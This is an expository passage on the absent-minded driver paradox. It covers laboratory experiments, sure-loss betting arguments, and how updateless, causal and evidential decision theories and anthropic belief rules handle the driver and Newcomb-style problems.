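Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, thought it impossible to make participants absent-minded with the standard methods of experimental economics, so they tested Gilboa's game instead, with two people playing the two agents. When participants had a new, randomly chosen partner each time, their behaviour strongly supported the equilibrium that matches the driver's best plan. According to Deck and Sarangi, when participants kept the same partner, one learned to exit and the other to continue, as in the uneven equilibrium.

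This suggests that people can find Gilboa's equilibria, but the design makes the other person's choice independent of their own, so it cannot show whether one driver should treat his own later choice as independent too. Deck and Sarangi add that people may be less willing to exit when someone else's money is also at stake.

The experimenters tried to make individual participants forgetful by dividing their attention. In each of 30 five-second periods, 54 students had to choose between exiting and continuing on a map while also matching letters for money. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, once for each exit. In a later memory test, the students averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, little better than the 7 expected from guessing. Finally, they chose a single action for both exits on four maps, as if programming a car in advance.

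On a map with payoffs of 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 at the end, 54% of participants took the first exit but in a later phase planned to continue. On a similar map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 3, 57% did. Only 24% on the first map and 31% on the second ended up where their plan would have taken them. But 64% also took the first exit on a map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, where the best plan and the best action at an intersection agree, so something other than the paradox must have contributed to their choices.

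The comparison is also flawed, as Levati and colleagues point out, because participants could vary their action between two appearances of the same map but had to choose one action for both exits when planning. Levati and colleagues avoided this problem by having all 144 of their participants choose probabilities at both stages. In the version where the second decision always followed the first, the average probability of continuing fell to 69% of its planned level. In another version, the computer assigned each participant's two choices to the intersections at random, so remembering a map didn't help participants tell which intersection a choice was for. The average probability still fell, to 85% of its planned level.

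A driver who takes his other choice as fixed has no reason to make this change. But participants did not necessarily reason like Piccione and Rubinstein's driver. They exited more often when they guessed that they were at the second intersection, even when the computer's random assignment made that guess no better than a coin toss. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. That would lead them to exit too often even if they did not believe that a present choice also controls a later one.

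### The argument from a sure loss

Milano and Perea agree with Aumann and colleagues that the driver reasons the same way at both intersections, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They think that because both selves are the same person at different times, a self who imagines changing his choice can reasonably suppose that the other self's choice changes too.

They divide the trip into two periods and split the probability of each complete course of events equally between the two periods. When the driver sees an intersection, he can rule out being in the second period after having left by the first exit. Ordinary updating then gives him the visit-frequency belief. On this account he learns something at an intersection, even though he knew in advance that he would reach one.

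The driver then chooses one p for both intersections and lets his belief change with it. His expected payoff is

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, about 0.53. The same expression results if q is set equal to p in Aumann and colleagues' formula before the driver chooses, instead of afterwards. His expected payoff at an intersection rises from 1.60 under the best plan to about 1.67, but the value of the plan in the bar falls from 1.33 to about 1.28. The average at an intersection counts each trip past the first exit twice, which favours a plan that gets more of those trips home. Milano and Perea accept that a driver who has to commit himself in advance should still choose 2/3.

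They support their answer with bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose a driver following the best plan thinks he has a 2/3 chance of ending up at home or the motel, and still thinks so when he reaches an intersection. In the bar, he accepts a bet that pays $2 if he ends up at either place and costs $3.50 if he does not. At each intersection, he accepts another that costs $1.25 if he ends up at either place and pays $3 if he does not. Each bet appears to gain him about 17 cents on average.

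The driver loses 50 cents overall whether he takes the first exit and makes the second bet once, or passes that exit and makes the bet twice. Milano and Perea prove that he is safe from every such pair of bets exactly when his odds of reaching home or the motel double at an intersection. In this example, those odds should rise from 2 to 1 in the bar to 4 to 1 on the road.

But Aumann and colleagues' driver already has these odds. He gives probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection and has a 1/3 chance of exiting there, so he believes he has a 1/5 chance of ending up in the disastrous area. The theorem therefore supports visit-frequency beliefs. Both sides use these beliefs, so it does not favour 0.53 over 2/3.

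It also depends on the driver judging each bet alone. Milano and Perea justify this by saying that he has no immediate control over whether he accepts the bet at the other intersection. If he assumed that he would accept at both, he would expect to lose 67 cents on the second bet and would refuse it, even if he kept his 2/3 belief. Milano and Perea thus hold his choice at the other intersection fixed when he bets, but let it change with his current choice when he decides whether to exit.

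## How does the test relate to updateless decision theory?

Each answer so far depends on what the driver holds fixed when he reconsiders his plan at an intersection. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), one should do what the best overall policy prescribes, as judged before any observation, so the driver doesn't reconsider his plan from the intersection. At each intersection, he works out which plan was best as judged in the bar, which is to continue with probability 2/3, and follows it.

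### The trip as a program

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, applied it to the driver in a 2009 post on the online forum LessWrong. He describes the trip as a short computer program that calls the driver's decision procedure with a random input. If the answer is "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise, the program calls the same procedure with a second random input, and the payoff is 4 if the answer is now "exit" and 1 if it is "continue". The procedure doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection. It returns "exit" for one third of the possible inputs because it calculates that this gives the highest average payoff.

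Without the random inputs, the procedure has to return the same answer both times, so under UDT the driver without a coin should continue, whereas the one-visit test gives him no answer.

This is one of Wei Dai's objections to action-optimality, Aumann, Hart and Perry's version of the test. He also objects that it is more complicated than choosing the best plan, and that several plans can be action-optimal when only one of them is best. He wondered why they had not simply let the driver remember or recompute the best plan. He suggested that they might have wanted a theory for humans and not been thinking of an AI that can modify itself to use any decision theory. He also thought they might have been trying to solve one case of inconsistency over time rather than find a rule for all such cases.

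Despite these objections, Aumann and colleagues agree with Wei Dai that the driver should choose the best plan before he leaves. They disagree about what justifies following it on the road.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai admitted that UDT "doesn't seem very satisfying" as an account of the driver's beliefs, because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection. He wanted a procedure that gives the right answers and, if possible, also makes sense of the driver's beliefs. One commenter replied that the probability cannot help the driver decide, because it depends on his decision. The driver has to choose p before he can calculate this probability, which is 1/(1 + p). This explains why UDT can do without the belief, but the belief still plays no part in the choice.

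### Taylor's result for agents without memory

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor connected UDT to an agent that does use such beliefs. Taylor's agent acts repeatedly, sees only its current observation and remembers nothing from earlier steps. For each observation, its policy assigns a probability to each action. A UDT agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff from the start, but searching through whole policies is an indirect way to decide what to do now. Taylor wanted a more direct description of how such an agent acts, partly hoping to find faster methods.

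The description combines causal decision theory (CDT) with the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for beliefs about where or who one is. In these problems, SIA gives visit-frequency beliefs. Taylor proved that every policy of updateless decision theory (UDT) is consistent with CDT plus SIA. This means that an agent with SIA beliefs can never raise its expected payoff by changing its action on a single occasion.

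A commenter pointed out that this result was already in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. Taylor's states are their decision points, the observations are their information sets, and consistency with CDT plus SIA is modified multi-selves consistency. The proofs work the same way. Unlike Piccione and Rubinstein, Taylor doesn't divide the expected number of visits by the total, so the driver's two intersections get weights of 1 and p. This doesn't affect which action is better, and it makes the condition hold automatically for observations that never occur.

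The reverse is false, since a policy can be consistent with CDT plus SIA without being the best. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, for example, a driver who always exits passes the test, while UDT tells him to continue. Taylor therefore described UDT as CDT plus SIA and some method for ensuring that the policy is the best overall. In hard problems, ensuring this takes most of the work.

The commenter also noted that preferring UDT because it does best when judged from before the start would be circular, since that standard is part of what is in dispute. The commenter thought a better reason is that an agent who follows UDT would not want to change how it makes decisions or hide evidence from its later self.

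### The same plan from evidential decision theory

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld responded to Taylor with a parallel result for evidential decision theory (EDT). It uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which in this version gives history-splitting beliefs. When an evidential driver considers continuing with probability p, he assumes he does so at both intersections. He then adds up the payoffs over every trip he might be on and every position he might be at on that trip.

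| Trip | Probability of the trip | Visits | Probability of each position | Payoff | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at the first intersection | 1 − p | 1 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |
| Continue, then exit | p(1 − p) | 2 | p(1 − p)/2 | 4 | 4p(1 − p) |
| Continue twice | p² | 2 | p²/2 | 1 | p² |

The total is 4p − 3p², the same as the expected payoff calculated in the bar, so the driver again chooses p = 2/3. The two match because SSA divides the probability of a longer trip between its two positions, and the sum adds the halves back together. The result extends to problems in which the agent might not see a given observation. The chance of seeing it at least once cannot depend on what the agent does after seeing it, so that chance doesn't affect the comparison between actions.

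Piccione and Rubinstein held the driver's belief about his location fixed in their calculation, which led him to 5/12 instead. In Oesterheld's sum, the beliefs change with p, and each is about a trip and a position together.

Oesterheld acknowledged that others had made the point before. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Grove and Halpern with showing that, with these beliefs, any given plan is worth the same at an intersection as in the bar. Schwarz's argument that a halfer escapes the paradox makes a version of the same point. Schwarz left open how a causal halfer should choose, because such a driver must know which odds he would pick at an intersection before he can work out which are best.

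Wei Dai objected that dividing the probabilities and adding them up again achieves nothing. Oesterheld agreed that the step has no mathematical purpose, and said it only gives an evidential agent the beliefs about its location that people usually expect it to have. Unlike UDT, the step gives the driver a belief about where he is, but that belief cancels out and does not affect his choice.

Briggs's chapter *Putting a Value on Beauty*, which shares its title with a 2010 paper, explains why CDT goes with SIA and EDT with SSA. Sleeping Beauty wakes one extra time on tails. A causal thirder accounts for this by giving tails a higher probability, while an evidential halfer doubles the stakes on tails. The two accept the same bets, and Briggs proves that no set of bets can guarantee either of them a loss.

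An evidential thirder counts the extra waking in both ways, which makes her easy to exploit. Before she goes to sleep, she accepts a bet that pays $15 on heads and costs $15 on tails. At each waking, she accepts another that costs $20 on heads and pays $5 on tails. She thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and expects to collect the $5 twice, so by her calculation the second bet breaks even:

(1/3)(−20) + (2/3)(10) = 0.

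Briggs adds a tiny amount to each payoff to make both bets attractive. She then loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

### Four ways to choose at an intersection

An evidential driver with SIA beliefs has the same problem. He continues with probability about 0.53, a figure that Schwarz and a commenter on Wei Dai's post both reached before Milano and Perea defended it. The commenter thought the calculation was right for pricing bets offered separately at each intersection, but wrong for deciding how to drive, because it double-counts trips through both intersections.

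The table compares this choice with three others.

| What the driver considers changing | His belief about where he is | Exit probability | Value before the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| This visit only | SIA | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| The whole rule | SIA, held fixed | 5/9 | 1.19 |
| The whole rule | SIA, moving with the rule | about 0.47 | 1.28 |
| The whole rule | SSA, moving with the rule | 1/3 | 4/3 |

The first row is modified multi-selves consistency, or CDT plus SIA, and the last is EDT plus SSA. Tewolde and colleagues treat these two pairings as the natural alternatives to choosing the best plan in advance. They call SIA "generalised thirding" and SSA "generalised double halving".

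The two pairings agree on the exit probability, but they are not the same theory. Under the best plan, a driver with SIA beliefs values the trip at 8/5 when he reaches an intersection, while a driver with SSA beliefs still values it at 4/3. Once the causal driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, he is also indifferent among all probabilities of continuing at this one, whereas the evidential driver strictly prefers 2/3.

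Schwarz sees this indifference as a problem for Aumann and colleagues. Suppose the driver has no coin with the ideal odds and must choose among a few other coins. The formula 4p − 3p² ranks them all and gives a fair coin a value of 5/4. Under Aumann and colleagues' formula, using a fair coin at an intersection is worth at least 3/2, whatever he expects to do at the other. Schwarz also asks how the driver can be sure that he would choose 2/3 at the other intersection if he has no reason to prefer it at either.

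Aumann and colleagues can answer that the driver chose 2/3 in the bar and has found no reason to change. But he then needs to remember that plan or work it out again, which is what Wei Dai proposed.

Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, later extended the comparison to all four pairings of halfing or thirding with EDT or CDT and found that each leads to a different solution.

### Are the three theories equivalent?

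Abram Demski, another decision theory researcher, proposed that CDT plus SIA, EDT plus SSA, and UDT are all equivalent, or "CDT=EDT=UDT" for short. Demski had previously argued that CDT and EDT agree when one describes a decision problem carefully enough. Taylor and Oesterheld's results seemed to extend this agreement to UDT, with the right rule for beliefs depending on whether one accepts CDT or EDT.

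Wei Dai replied that it was wrong to equate the theories, because they differ in how well they coordinate an agent's choices. He ranked CDT plus SIA lowest, since it cannot reliably coordinate even two choices that follow the same observation. In his variant with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a driver using CDT plus SIA can stick to a plan of always exiting. A driver using EDT plus SSA cannot, because when he considers continuing, he expects to continue both times and get 2.

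But EDT plus SSA, as Oesterheld defines it, holds fixed what the agent does after other observations. The person who chooses left or right twice, forgetting her first choice, can tell the two occasions apart, so they count as different observations. She can therefore still get stuck going left both times.

Wei Dai ranked UDT highest because it can also coordinate choices made after different observations. The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for one observation at a time, which is probably enough for coordination in some cases. Other cases seem to need UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. Demski accepted the correction.

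Oesterheld agreed that EDT plus SSA falls short here and saw no good way to fix it. An agent may prefer one policy after one observation and a different policy after another, so it must judge whole policies from a point before the scenario begins to have consistent preferences over them. Accounting for links between choices after different observations can make the problem worse. Oesterheld cited an example by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer in which the parallel with UDT fails when an evidential agent accounts for these links.

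### Extending the test to Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because an agent who does so should expect to find the $1 million. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes.

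Yudkowsky (2016), in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, notes that the driver's problem belongs to the same family, although it needs no predictor. The driver's choices match because his memory is poor.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, bring the two problems together. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, who cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. With equal probabilities, taking one box is worth

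0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both, so CDT now recommends one box. The simulated choice and the real one are like the driver's two intersections, and Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3 applies. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might reason this way even if nobody runs a literal simulation, on the view that anything certain to act exactly as it does counts as a copy.

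"Best before the start" also needs a definition. The driver's plan in the bar causes what he does at both intersections, so CDT and EDT agree about which plan is best. But in a Newcomb problem where the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent planning later in life would still choose to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues use the evidential standard, under which the best policy is to take one box.

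The approach becomes harder to apply when the other party resembles the agent without copying it. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each have to cooperate or defect. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she believes that Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

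1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can explain this formula by imagining that Theodora simulates her three times on each occasion, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA she thinks she is real with probability 1/7. Three policies pass the one-visit test. Cooperating with probability about 0.88 is the best possible policy, worth about 2.19 as judged before the start. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability about 0.36 is the worst possible policy, worth about 1.68.

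Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy always passes the test when simulations can reproduce the other party's behaviour exactly. This is possible if that behaviour is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. If the behaviour is only continuous (it never jumps), a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes, and the best policies in those models approach the best policy in the original problem.

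When the behaviour is also smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, they don't need simulations. They extend visit-frequency beliefs by adding extra weight to each part of the world that depends on the agent, enough to account for how that part's behaviour would shift if the agent's policy changed slightly. A policy then passes exactly when no small change to it would, to a first approximation, raise the expected payoff, so the best policy always passes.

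This makes the best policy consistent with CDT, but it gives an agent little independent reason to hold the beliefs. Infinitely many sets of weights would work equally well, and Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. A UDT agent chooses the best policy without using these beliefs.

The one-visit test depends on small changes in policy having small effects, so the approach fails when the other party's behaviour can change abruptly. For example, a predictor might treat an agent who is certain to take one box differently from one who is almost certain. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such abrupt changes, the only best policy fails the test under all reasonable beliefs of this kind. By "reasonable" they mean that an agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, expects its choice to affect what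 that copy does, and gives no probability to situations that its policy never leads to.

It also fails when copies cannot randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the simulation and the real agent toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average and passes the test. If they must share a coin, they always make the same choice, so any box the agent takes is empty and the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so it expects to gain 50 cents by paying for one. The best policy therefore fails the test, as it does for the driver without a coin, while a UDT agent takes neither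 box.
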